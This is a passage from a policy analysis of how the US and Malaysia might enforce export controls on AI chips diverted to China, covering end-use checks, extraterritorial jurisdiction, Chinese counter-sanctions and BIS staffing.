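Malaysia has a more direct offence. Since July 2025, anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, has needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The rule does not cover sales between Malaysian companies and is little use against chips that left before it took effect. Police might then have to rely on other offences, such as a false customs declaration.

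Malaysian officials seem unsure how far their powers go. In November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that some tenants of Malaysian data centres had imported GPUs and later reexported them, and that the Digital Ministry was reviewing whether existing laws could be used against this (The Vanguard USA, *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*, 2026). Less than two weeks later the digital minister said that Malaysia already had controls, citing the 2010 act and the 2025 requirements (The Jakarta Post, *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says*, 2026).

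Other places have narrower laws. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its trade blacklist in June 2025, so Taiwanese exporters need permission to send them strategic goods. But a new Chinese front company would not be on that list. Thailand's 2019 law on strategic trade mainly covers items that could help build weapons of mass destruction.

A local offence also helps US prosecutors, who can ask Malaysia for bank records and witness statements under a mutual legal assistance treaty in force since 2009. Such treaties often let a government refuse if the conduct would not be a crime under its own law.

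### How an end-use check works

An end-use check needs less evidence than a prosecution. BIS picks shipments to check based on a licence application, an export record, a tip or a flag. It may check a buyer before deciding on a licence, or visit after delivery to see whether the goods arrived. The inspector is usually either a BIS export control officer posted abroad or an agent who has flown in from the United States.

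US inspectors cannot carry out official work in another country without its government's agreement. Some governments want to approve or attend visits, while others are content with a general understanding. The company must also agree, because the inspectors have no warrant.

At a data centre, the inspector can count the servers, compare serial numbers with the supplier's records, and ask for invoices and the names of customers who rent the machines, but cannot open a locked room or make anyone answer.

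Smugglers can move the stickers onto dummy servers, as they allegedly did in the New York case, so a better test is to choose a few machines at random, have the operator switch them on, and read the identity numbers stored in the chips. If 75 of 125 servers in a room are dummies, an inspector who tests three has a 94 percent chance of finding at least one, and testing five raises that to 99 percent. But if only five are dummies, testing five finds one less than a fifth of the time, so detecting a small theft would require testing every server.

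The inspector then reports to BIS that the check was satisfactory, found a problem, or could not be completed. Even a satisfactory check covers only the day of the visit. Someone could move the servers the next morning, so it helps to combine checks with location software.

Refusing a check is not usually a crime, but it can put a company on the Unverified List or the Entity List. Crowell & Moring's *BIS announces addition of 32 entities to the Entity List* (2025) lists evasion of end-use checks among the reasons for the September 2025 additions. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, those 32 entries included two in the United Arab Emirates and one each in Singapore and Taiwan. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export restrictions expanded to more Chinese, Russian, other entities* also cites evasive or misleading behaviour during checks as one reason for a round of additions in November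 2024. That round covered 40 organisations, including two in Malaysia and one in Singapore.

### Checks inside China

Checks in mainland China go through the commerce ministry under a 2004 understanding between the US and Chinese governments. BIS asks the ministry to arrange a visit, and Chinese officials accompany the inspectors. The user therefore knows that inspectors are coming, and the ministry can delay or decline the visit.

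These checks sometimes produce results. In December 2022, two months after announcing its 60-day limit for completing checks, BIS removed 25 Chinese parties from the Unverified List because the ministry had helped it check them.

This kind of check could resolve a flag on a chip that entered China lawfully. If a company has a licence for H200s in Shanghai and one of them appears to be in Shenzhen, an inspector could visit the Shanghai site and see whether the chip is missing. Smuggled Blackwell chips are much harder to check. No licence names their user, so BIS would not know which building to ask to inspect, and the ministry has little reason to help US officials find chips that Chinese companies want.

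China sometimes acts against smuggled chips for its own reasons. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Chinese customs officers had stepped up inspections for Nvidia chips as Beijing pushed companies to buy domestic ones. Any resulting seizures would take chips away from their buyers, but BIS could not count on receiving the names or serial numbers.

### Why host governments are cautious

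Malaysia has a lot of money at stake. Data centre and cloud projects made up 123.5 billion ringgit, or about 35 percent, of the 350.4 billion in investment that the government approved in the first nine months of 2026. The bank CIMB estimated that the new US restrictions could take 0.19 percentage points off growth in 2027 in the worst case, with a six-month disruption to data centres and delays to a quarter of construction, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That is a modest loss for an economy growing at about 5 percent a year, but it would fall on an industry that the government has worked hard to attract.

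China is Malaysia's largest trading partner, and Chinese companies rent many of its data centres. In a trade agreement with the United States in October 2025, Malaysia promised to align with US export controls. China's commerce ministry expressed "grave concerns". The agreement's future has been uncertain since February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had prompted it. Companies can also face direct pressure from China, whose commerce ministry warned in May 2025 that anyone who helped enforce US restrictions on Huawei's AI chips could be breaking Chinese law.

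Sovereignty matters too. Johari has presented compliance as a choice for buyers who want American chips. "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip," he said at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 18 November, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. On this view, the United States and Malaysia each enforce their own rules, so Malaysia would be responsible for acting when a chip leaves without a Malaysian permit, but perhaps not when a Chinese company uses a chip in Johor.

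Malaysian officials also say they lack evidence. Johari had seen no documents showing that tenants had traded or reexported chips, and wanted to see shipping manifests before acting. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. This is reasonable for a minister whose police will have to prove a case in court, but it could also become an excuse for waiting.

### Each government wants the other's records

On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Customs declarations may not help much, because a server with restricted chips can fall under the same customs code as an ordinary one.

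BIS will soon have much of that list from licence applications, which name the buyer and the site. For sales to American groups, exporters must instead send BIS a monthly report with the parties, destination, product and quantity, according to National Law Review. The required details do not include serial numbers, which customs officers would need to identify a particular server as it leaves the country. US law keeps licence information from the public, but Commerce can release it if doing so serves the national interest.

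Malaysia plans to collect its own records. Under the plan Johari announced on 12 November, data centres would have to disclose how much electricity they use and how many GPUs they import. The duty would apply only to GPUs under US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post. The government expects to introduce its data centre bill in 2027.

Electricity figures would reveal only large losses at small sites. The 75 missing servers could draw up to about 1.05 megawatts. If the data centre had only the original 125 servers, its maximum demand would fall from 1.75 megawatts to 0.7, which an official could hardly miss. At a site using 50 megawatts, the same loss would be about 2 percent and could be mistaken for an ordinary change in workload. According to The Vanguard USA, Tom's Hardware noted that Johari had not said whether operators would have to give GPU models and serial numbers, or whether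 officials would inspect sites. Both would provide far more information than the electricity data.

Many data centres offer colocation, where they provide the building, power and cooling while tenants bring their own servers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, that colocation operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power, and that confidentiality agreements bind most data centres. He suggested a secure channel for reporting to the authorities.

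### Agreements

One way to get a country's help is to offer something in return, as the United States has done with the United Arab Emirates. The UAE promised stronger protections against diversion when it signed an AI agreement with the United States in May 2025, according to the White House. In July 2026, BIS published a separate rule giving the country "enhanced favorable treatment", in the words of the rule's title. Applications to send advanced chips there now start with a presumption of approval, according to A&O Shearman.

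BIS reviews licence applications for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil case by case, considering how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government coordinates with the agency on enforcement. A data centre that has done nothing wrong could be denied a licence because its government is slow to investigate somebody else. That is unfair to the data centre, but it gives a rich and well-connected industry a reason to lobby for better enforcement at home.

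The United States could offer the transit country easier licences in exchange for prompt inspections and shared customs data. It would gain more from this than from a general promise to cooperate, because it could check each month whether the data had arrived. But licences are awkward to withdraw once billions of dollars have gone into buildings.

### Pressure

Under the November rule, Commerce will also monitor countries that tolerate evasion and consider measures against them, including import restrictions, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Foreign companies and people involved could end up on the Entity List or face temporary bans on receiving US exports.

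BIS uses the Entity List often, so that threat is credible. Import restrictions on a whole country would be a much bigger step. Malaysia assembles and tests chips for many American companies, so the restrictions would hurt those companies too. It is also hard to tell whether a government tolerates smuggling or has too few inspectors, and punishing a government that lacks inspectors would probably not lead to more inspections.

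Malaysia's response is the best available test of whether pressure works:

| Date | US action or news | Malaysian response |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Bloomberg reports a draft US rule to restrict AI chips for Malaysia and Thailand | Ten days later, Malaysia introduces its permit rule |
| 12 November 2026 | US scrutiny of Megaspeed is in the news | Johari announces the disclosure plan, but has no plans to investigate Megaspeed's local unit, Speedmatrix |
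| 16–18 November 2026 | BIS releases the new rule | Johari tells data centres to comply; Malaysia is now investigating the unit |
| 23–25 November 2026 | BIS blacklists Megaspeed and related companies | Malaysia pledges to tell data centres not to host or serve them |

CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reported the Speedmatrix investigation on 18 November, six days after Reuters reported that none was planned. The timing suggests that pressure worked, although the growing Megaspeed scandal might have forced an investigation anyway. The disclosure plan came four days before BIS released its rule, so the threat in the published rule cannot explain the plan.

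On 25 November Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said of the US rules, "We will comply," and added that he expected the two sides to find common ground. He also said Malaysia had never approved the shipments. His government disputes one detail of the blacklisting, saying only two of the three companies BIS described as Malaysian are Malaysian.

None of the steps in the table is a prosecution. Pressure seems to produce rules and promises within days, but it cannot make up for missing manifests or inexperienced investigators. It may also discourage governments from admitting that they have found a smuggling network, since the admission is evidence that their controls are weak. BIS could reduce that risk by saying publicly that finding and prosecuting such cases will count in a country's favour.

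### What to ask Malaysia about the 75 servers

A vague request for help would probably get the reply Johari has already given. The US embassy should instead give Malaysian officials the serial numbers, the reseller's invoice, the data centre's address and the dates of the last location report from Malaysia and the first from Shenzhen. If the software reported daily, customs officers would need to search only a day or two of export declarations for the names of the data centre, its tenants and its freight firm.

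The first task in Malaysia would be to secure the 50 servers that are still there. Customs officers could watch for them at the ports while police apply for a search warrant. If BIS blacklisted the data centre first, the owners would have a reason to move the remaining servers and delete their emails. The two governments would do better to agree on the timing, so that the search comes a few hours before the announcement. This means trusting Malaysian officials with the secret, so BIS may prefer to tell only a small group of investigators at first.

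The likely charge depends on how the servers left. If the data centre exported them without a permit after July 2025, it broke Malaysian law, whether or not it also broke US law. If it lied to the reseller about its plans, fraud may be easier to prove. If a tenant owned the servers and removed them at night, the data centre may be a witness, and its gate logs could be the best evidence.

Malaysian police could not arrest the buyer in Shenzhen, but the bank records they seized might give BIS a name for the Entity List.

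If Malaysia declined to act, the United States could ask for an end-use check, which requires much less of the host government than a police investigation. The inspector's count would give Malaysian officials some of the written evidence that Johari says he lacks, though it would not show who took the missing servers.

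## How far US law reaches a chip already in China

Malaysian police can search the data centre that lost the 75 servers in the Shenzhen example, but neither they nor US agents can enter the building in Shenzhen where the servers now run. The United States still applies its export rules to whoever holds the servers. Supporters of the four responses disagree about how much effect those rules have. Those who favour blacklists and prosecutions point out that companies worldwide follow US rules because they need American goods, customers or banks. Those who prefer repair cutoffs or help from the transit country doubt that a buyer who already has the chips will care about those rules.

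A state's power to make a rule is separate from its power to enforce it. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, which settled disputes between states, found nothing to stop Turkey from applying its own law to a collision at sea, for which it had prosecuted a French ship's officer. The court also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. Turkey could try the officer because he had come ashore in Turkey.

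### Why US rules cover a chip made in Taiwan

The EAR covers goods made in the United States, wherever they are now, and goods located there, including foreign goods passing through. A server that leaves a Californian factory is therefore a US export even if its chips came from Taiwan. The EAR also covers many foreign products in which controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of the value, with a lower threshold for a few destinations, such as Iran.

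Most Nvidia chips come from the Taiwanese factories of TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, and many never pass through the United States. BIS covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which puts some foreign-made goods under US export law because US technology or equipment was used to make them. The United States adopted the first version in 1959. BIS wrote one for advanced chips in October 2022, and it has three tests:

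1. The chip, or the computer that contains it, is in one of the controlled performance categories, such as 3A090.
2. The manufacturer made it directly from certain US technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment came from such technology or software.
3. The person sending it knows that it is going to a destination or buyer that the rule covers.

A Blackwell chip passes the second test because every leading chip factory uses American machines. Whether it passes the third depends on the shipment. The rule may not cover a seller in Taiwan who honestly believes that a chip will stay in a permitted country, but it does cover the data centre that later sends the same chip to Shenzhen.

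BIS has applied the same idea more aggressively to chipmaking equipment. Under rules from December 2024, a foreign machine can come under US law because it contains a single chip from a factory with American equipment, according to the law firm Covington. BIS told exporters to treat any chip in such a machine as a warning sign. But it exempted some shipments from countries whose own controls it considers equivalent, which avoids conflict with governments that already cooperate. BIS has also dropped an earlier extension to AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, in its November 2026 rule, according to Holland & Knight.

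In its broadest claim of jurisdiction, BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US law, because Huawei had probably designed them with American software or had them made with American equipment. On that reasoning, a Chinese company could break US law by using a Huawei chip in China.

### Liability at each resale

A chip stays under US jurisdiction after its first buyer resells it. Each reexport may need its own licence, and so may a transfer within one country to a new user or for a new use. Foreign resellers, like exporters, can be liable for violations even without fault, as BIS warned in its notice on the Affiliates Rule.

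In the Shenzhen example, the data centre needed a licence to send the 75 servers to China. If the buyer there sells 20 of them to a company in Beijing, that sale also needs a licence, even if neither company has ever dealt with an American.

The November rule applies the same principle to data centres that rent out computing power. Those that already supply more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The rule also removes the 25 percent threshold for these uses, so a data centre cannot avoid the rule by putting controlled American chips in a foreign server worth far more than the chips.

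The rules also apply to Chinese companies abroad. BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that they cover companies whose ultimate parent is in China (Rosenbaum and Levitt of Holland & Knight, 2026), so a Malaysian subsidiary of a Shenzhen firm is a restricted buyer.

### The objection from international law

Governments generally accept that a state may regulate what happens on its territory and what its citizens do abroad. Many also accept rules against foreign conduct that threatens a state's security or has serious effects inside it. Critics say a chip has no nationality, so none of these principles lets the United States regulate its sale by a Malaysian company to a Chinese one.

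America's allies made this argument long before China did. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, including equipment they made under American licences. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and a Dutch court ordered an American-owned company in the Netherlands to deliver its equipment despite the US ban. Reagan lifted the restrictions that November.

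China's foreign ministry called the November 2026 chip rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The ministry also accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between China and other countries.

The US replies that nobody has to use American design software or chipmaking machines, and that companies that do so know the conditions. It also cites security, because anyone could avoid a restriction on sales to China if it ended at the first foreign buyer, simply by routing the sale through one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a version of this security reason for the November rule in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describing the rule's aim as preventing companies from getting round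 existing limits through data centres in third countries.

China has also weakened its objection by copying the method. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths or with Chinese rare-earth technology. It suspended the rule a month later as part of the trade truce.

The US claim seems strongest against a data centre that promised not to reexport the servers and then did so. It is much weaker against a sale between two Chinese companies that promised nothing. But a US court would still apply ECRA to either case if the defendant were before it, because Congress expressly included reexports and transfers abroad. It is harder to get the defendant, or something the defendant owns, into a place where a US order can be enforced.

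### Arrests

The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and it suspended its agreement with Hong Kong in 2020. It has treaties with Malaysia and Singapore, but extradition normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. A fraud charge may therefore be more useful than an export charge.

US courts cannot reach a suspect in Shenzhen while he stays there, but prosecutors can keep an indictment secret and wait for him to travel. In August 2023 police in Cyprus arrested Arthur Petrov, a Russian-German citizen whom US prosecutors accused of buying American microelectronics for a supplier to Russia's military. Cyprus extradited him a year later. The fugitive in the Super Micro case has so far avoided arrest.

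A country that arrests a Chinese executive for the United States may face retaliation from China. Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, in December 2018 because US prosecutors accused her of misleading a bank about business in Iran. Days later China detained two Canadians. Meng fought extradition for almost three years, then reached an agreement with US prosecutors and flew home in September 2021. China released the two men the same day. Malaysia would have good reason to consider this before handing over a Chinese executive.

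China also restricts the evidence that foreign prosecutors can collect there. A 2018 law generally forbids people in China from helping with foreign criminal proceedings without official approval, so a warehouse worker in Shenzhen who testified without it could get into trouble.

### Fines and frozen assets

BIS can impose a penalty on a foreign company, but the company needs a reason to pay. In 2013 Computerlinks FZCO, a distributor in Dubai, agreed to pay $2.8 million over American internet-filtering devices that ended up in Syria after it told the manufacturer they were for Iraq and Afghanistan. As a distributor of American products, it could not easily ignore a US penalty, whereas a trading company in Shenzhen with no US property, no American suppliers and one bank account in yuan could.

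The Treasury has a more powerful financial tool than BIS, whose Entity List only restricts what can be supplied to a company. Putting a company on the Treasury's main sanctions list freezes its property in the United States or in the hands of US persons anywhere, and bars US persons from dealing with it. But the effect of these sanctions depends on the target's need for dollars. Fortune (2026) reported that China's private oil refineries, which depend less on the US financial system than state-owned ones do, have been more willing to risk US sanctions, and that payments in yuan are harder for US authorities to see.

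### Seizures

US agents can seize chips that have not left the United States. By December 2025 they had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash in the Texas smuggling investigation.

Goods abroad are harder to recover, but the United States has done it with a plane. Mahan Air, an Iranian airline under a US denial order, transferred an American-made Boeing 747 to a Venezuelan cargo company without US permission. Argentina grounded the plane when it landed there in 2022, a US court issued a seizure warrant, and the plane arrived in Florida in February 2024. The US claim rested on an illegal reexport between two foreign companies. If the 75 servers had stopped at a Malaysian port, the United States could have asked Malaysia to detain them and hand them over. It cannot expect such help from China, and servers are also much easier to hide than a plane.

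### Blacklists

A blacklist can work without help from foreign governments if suppliers fear US penalties more than they want the sale. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei in May 2020, after BIS tightened the foreign direct product rule against Huawei, and stopped deliveries that September. TSMC gave up one of its largest customers, but it needed American machines to make chips for everyone else and was planning a factory in Arizona.

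The US blacklist made the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC drop Huawei as a customer, but Huawei found a way round this, and TSMC supplied it by accident. In 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made component in one of Huawei's Ascend processors. The component matched a chip that TSMC had made for the Chinese design company Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. BIS blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, and Reuters reported that April that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

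Huawei has also turned to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. A US threat to cut off supplies has less force against SMIC, which is itself on the Entity List. A blacklist therefore becomes less effective as more of the target's suppliers also lose access to American goods. Supporters of blacklisting can fairly reply that SMIC's chips have been slower and harder to produce in large numbers than TSMC's.

### China's counter-measures

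China has spent six years building laws to punish companies that carry out foreign restrictions. Much of the table draws on Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026).

| Chinese measure | What it allows | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List (2020) | Limits on trade, investment and travel for foreign companies that cut off Chinese ones without a commercial reason | TechInsights, October 2025 |
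| Blocking rules (January 2021) | Orders forbidding people and companies in China to follow a foreign measure | US sanctions on five refineries, May 2026 |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (June 2021) | Counter-sanctions by the government, and lawsuits by Chinese companies against those who carry out foreign restrictions | Wingtech's suit against its Dutch subsidiary Nexperia, May 2026 |
| State Council Order 835 (April 2026) | Bans on helping with foreign measures that China considers an improper use of jurisdiction, and a "malicious entity list" | EU subsidy investigations of Nuctech, May 2026, and JD.com, August 2026 |

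The entry for TechInsights comes closest to a chip diversion case. China restricted the firm, which had found evidence of a breach of US rules, and barred Chinese organisations from giving it information.

In May 2025, China's commerce ministry cited the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in a warning about the US guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS had by then softened its announcement, which had originally called using the chips "anywhere in the world" a violation. The ministry also aimed the warning at companies outside China, such as a Malaysian data centre deciding whether to buy the chips.

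China's blocking rules were mostly a threat until 2 May 2026, when the commerce ministry issued its first order under them. The order forbids people and companies in China to comply with US sanctions on five refineries accused of buying Iranian oil. It also binds Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, whatever their head office tells them, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). Violators face warnings, correction orders and fines, but the rules do not specify the size of the fines.

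China took five years to use its blocking rules but only about a month to use Order 835, when it banned cooperation with an EU investigation of Nuctech, which makes security scanners. The EU had asked for records in China, including from Chinese banks, but had not imposed any penalty. A US demand for the Shenzhen buyer's bank records could bring the same response.

The reach of Order 835 is unclear. Morrison Foerster reads the Nuctech ban as covering people and companies within China. Debevoise notes that the ban covers any "organization or individual" and so arguably applies abroad, but questions what it would require of people outside China. Officials have a lot of discretion. According to Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire*, they judge a foreign measure by its conformity with international law, its connection to the conduct and the harm to China, and key terms remain undefined.

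A companion regulation on supply chains, Order 834, lets officials act against anyone who breaks Chinese law while collecting supply chain information in China. This could include a private investigator looking for smuggled servers in Shenzhen.

In September, Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026) listed two cases in which China had used Order 835, both concerning the EU rather than US chip controls. On 17 November the commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted with its new chip rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The blocking rules seem suited to this dispute, because they deal with foreign laws that stop Chinese companies trading normally with third countries, and the new rule limits what those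 companies can obtain through Malaysia and Singapore.

### A company caught between both laws

Suppose the maker of the 75 servers has a subsidiary in Shenzhen, and the buyer asks it to replace a faulty board. The maker knows about the diversion, so General Prohibition Ten forbids the repair. If the subsidiary refuses, the buyer could sue it in a Chinese court for carrying out a discriminatory foreign restriction. Ending a contract to comply with foreign sanctions could also lead to an official investigation, according to Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction*.

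Chinese companies have begun filing such lawsuits. In early 2026 Haiyue, a state-controlled energy company, sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two US banks for about $40 million plus interest. The banks had held up its payment to a Hong Kong company that the US Treasury later accused of being an Iranian front. Haiyue was not under sanctions. Courts in Beijing and Shanghai accepted the cases, which were still pending when the law firm Morrison Foerster described them. In a separate case, Wingtech is asking for about $1.2 billion.

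The buyer of smuggled chips has a reason not to sue, however, because it would have to identify itself and explain how it got the servers. That would reveal its name to BIS and might attract the attention of Chinese customs officers. A lawful owner in China does not have this worry, so wrongly flagging a chip is more likely to lead to a lawsuit than correctly flagging one.

A company in this position can ask either government for relief. For sanctions cases, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs suggests applying to China's commerce ministry for an exemption or to the US Treasury for a licence. For a chip repair, the US request would go to BIS. The company can also look for an ordinary commercial reason to refuse the repair, such as a warranty that excludes machines from unauthorised sellers. This is sensible because the Unreliable Entity List is meant for companies that cut off supplies without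 a commercial reason. However, a Chinese court might see the reason as a pretext.

Handing over information is riskier than refusing a repair. BIS might ask the server maker for the subsidiary's emails with the buyer. Debevoise advises companies to avoid overly broad requests to business partners and to keep raw data inside China where possible. That advice protects the company in China, but it would keep some of the best evidence from US investigators.

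A company that can't find a compromise will usually obey the government that can hurt it more. Nvidia and the big American server makers will follow US law, because a denial order could end their foreign sales, while a repair shop in Shenzhen will follow Chinese law. The outcome is uncertain for companies that need both countries, such as a Malaysian data centre with American chips and Chinese tenants.

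### The four responses compared

| Response | Who must obey | Where it works | What stops it | What it affects in the Shenzhen example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklisting | Suppliers of goods under US rules, in any country | Wherever suppliers need American goods, customers or banks | Front companies, and suppliers that are already cut off | The next shipment: the 40 servers the data centre still has on order. The 600 chips keep running |
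| Punishing exporters and sellers | Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers the chip | The United States, countries that extradite, and companies with assets or business to lose | No extradition from China, and no assets within reach | The people: the reseller if it broke the law, and any suspect who travels |
| Cutting off updates and repairs | Nvidia, the server maker and anyone else who knows of the violation | Official support and parts, including in China | Independent repair shops, free drivers and possibly Chinese lawsuits | The chips, slowly: they run until parts fail or the software is too old |
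| Working with Malaysia | People and companies in Malaysia, under Malaysian law | Malaysia, including its ports | Weak evidence, political caution and the Chinese border | The people in Malaysia and the 50 servers still there. Their records may also name the buyer |

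## How many cases the enforcement staff can handle

BIS can blacklist a company or fine an exporter only if its staff have time to open a case. The agents who would look for the 75 servers in Shenzhen also investigate shipments to Russia and illegal firearms exports. BIS already has more leads than it can follow, so supporters of the four responses disagree about whether better detection would help.

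### Cases and leads per agent

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Congress in mid-2025, in its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026*, that each agent was handling an average of 26 cases and another 19 leads. The same document elsewhere gives 23 cases per agent and does not explain the difference. Both numbers are far above the 6 to 10 cases that BIS reports for agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI).

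BIS had about 150 criminal investigators at the time, which implies 3,450 to 3,900 open cases and about 2,850 leads. BIS does not say how many of these cases and leads concern AI chips. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that enforcement officials still had "more cases and leads than they can handle", but gave no new figure per agent.

These numbers come from BIS, which was asking for money, and nobody outside the agency has been able to check them. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked how BIS had worked out its staffing needs, BIS described a model but did not hand it over, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). BIS last assessed its whole workload in 2016 and has no long-term workforce plan, though Commerce agreed to write one.

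GAO's figures support the claim that work has grown faster than staff. BIS added 185 parties to the Entity List in 2013 and 465 in 2023, an increase of 151 percent. End-use checks rose by 46 percent over the same period. Enforcement positions grew by 44 percent between 2013 and 2024, from 171 to 247.

### Money requested and posts filled

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
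|---|---|---|---|
| BIS budget | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $86 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 12 (mid-2025) | 25 | 65 |

BIS asked for $303 million for fiscal 2026 and received $235 million, less than half of the increase it wanted. Its 2027 request includes 290 more agents, 57 staff to develop leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

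Congress seems willing to pay for most of this. In May, the House Appropriations Committee approved *H.R. 8845* (2026), which would give BIS the full $450 million. A Senate draft from mid-November would provide $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Neither bill had become law by mid-November. The government was running on a stopgap budget that expires on 11 December, and the Senate committee had not said when it would debate its bills, as The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reported. A stopgap normally continues the previous year's spending, so it would not pay for hundreds of new agents.

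It is also unclear how many of the existing posts are filled. Commerce says it has increased the number of agents but has published no figure. BIS employs fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them abroad, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Atlantic and CBS. If Kessler's 25 positions abroad are all for agents, about half are empty, but some may be for analysts or other staff. GAO found that 9 percent of all BIS positions were vacant in September 2024. Former officials estimate that up to 50 skilled employees have left over 18 months, including specialists in chips and enforcement.

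Some agents have also had other duties. The Atlantic reported in November 2026 that three or four BIS agents at a time were guarding Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Commerce said the assignments were temporary and a response to credible threats. If those agents had average caseloads, their absence left 78 to 104 cases without their usual investigator. Nobody has shown that the assignments delayed a chip case.

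If BIS filled all 290 new agent posts, it would have between 440 and 490 agents, and the caseload implied by its 2025 figures would fall to between 7 and 9 cases per agent, about the same as at the FBI. But the new agents would also start working on the 2,850 leads, and if half of those became cases, the load would be 10 to 12 per agent. Gregory Dunlap, who ran BIS's Los Angeles field office, expected more money to bring both faster investigations and more of them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025).

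### One officer for Southeast Asia

In mid-2025 BIS had 12 export control officers in ten cities abroad, and Singapore was the only one of those cities in Southeast Asia. A single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, according to *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* (Dorsey, 2025), a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. That territory includes all four Southeast Asian countries covered by the November 2026 rule.

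BIS completed more than 1,440 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024. If the 12 officers had done all of them, each would have made about 120 that year, or one every two working days. Visiting agents did some of the checks, so the officers made fewer. Even at that pace, one person could not visit 200 suspicious data centres in a year.

New officers would lead to more checks sooner than new agents would lead to more prosecutions, because a check takes only days. Kessler did not say where the 40 extra officials in the 2027 request would go. If five of them went to Southeast Asia and each made 60 checks a year, half the pace above, they could make 300 a year.

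### What the Justice Department, FBI and Homeland Security add

BIS can impose civil penalties itself, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. BIS has agents working in 14 FBI field offices and two HSI offices, where they can call on colleagues from a much larger agency.

The Megaspeed case shows how Commerce and the Justice Department can divide the work. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, and inspected a site with Singaporean officials the next month, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Commerce agents interviewed a Megaspeed executive during that visit. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

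A former law enforcement official told CBS News that the New York case over Super Micro's servers also started at BIS before the FBI joined (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*). Other sources told CBS that BIS investigators had begun sending Nvidia cases to the FBI because of interference from Lutnick and other senior officials, an allegation Lutnick's spokesman calls "completely false". If these sources are right, the transfers are weak evidence of a staff shortage.

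After BIS hands a case to the FBI, prosecutors still need a BIS specialist to determine that the goods required a licence, and sometimes to explain this to a jury. In mid-2025 BIS had 33 technical staff for this, or about one for every five agents. The 38 engineers in the 2027 request would be one for every seven or eight new agents, so cases could wait for engineers rather than agents. That should matter less for AI chips than for obscure machine parts, because the licence determination for one Blackwell server will usually apply to the next.

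### How long each response takes

BIS counts the checks, listings and cases it completes, but GAO found that these counts leave out the time and staff each task takes. So there is no official figure for how much staff time a blacklisting file or a trial requires. The dates of known cases show how long each one lasted, which is much longer than the time staff spent working on it, because a file can sit for months while lawyers collect documents.

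| Response | Elapsed time in known cases |
|---|---|
| Site visit | Megaspeed: about a month after BIS asked for the sales records |
| Blacklisting | Megaspeed: about two to three years from the start of the investigation |
| Civil settlement | Cadence: almost four and a half years from BIS's subpoena. Applied Materials: about three and a half years from its first subpoena |
| Criminal case | New York: about seven months from indictment to Sun's guilty plea, and a year to the date set for Liaw's trial |

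The criminal row leaves out the investigation before the indictment. Heavy workloads explain only part of these delays. A company under subpoena may want to go slowly, and Commerce may have had other reasons to leave Megaspeed off the list.

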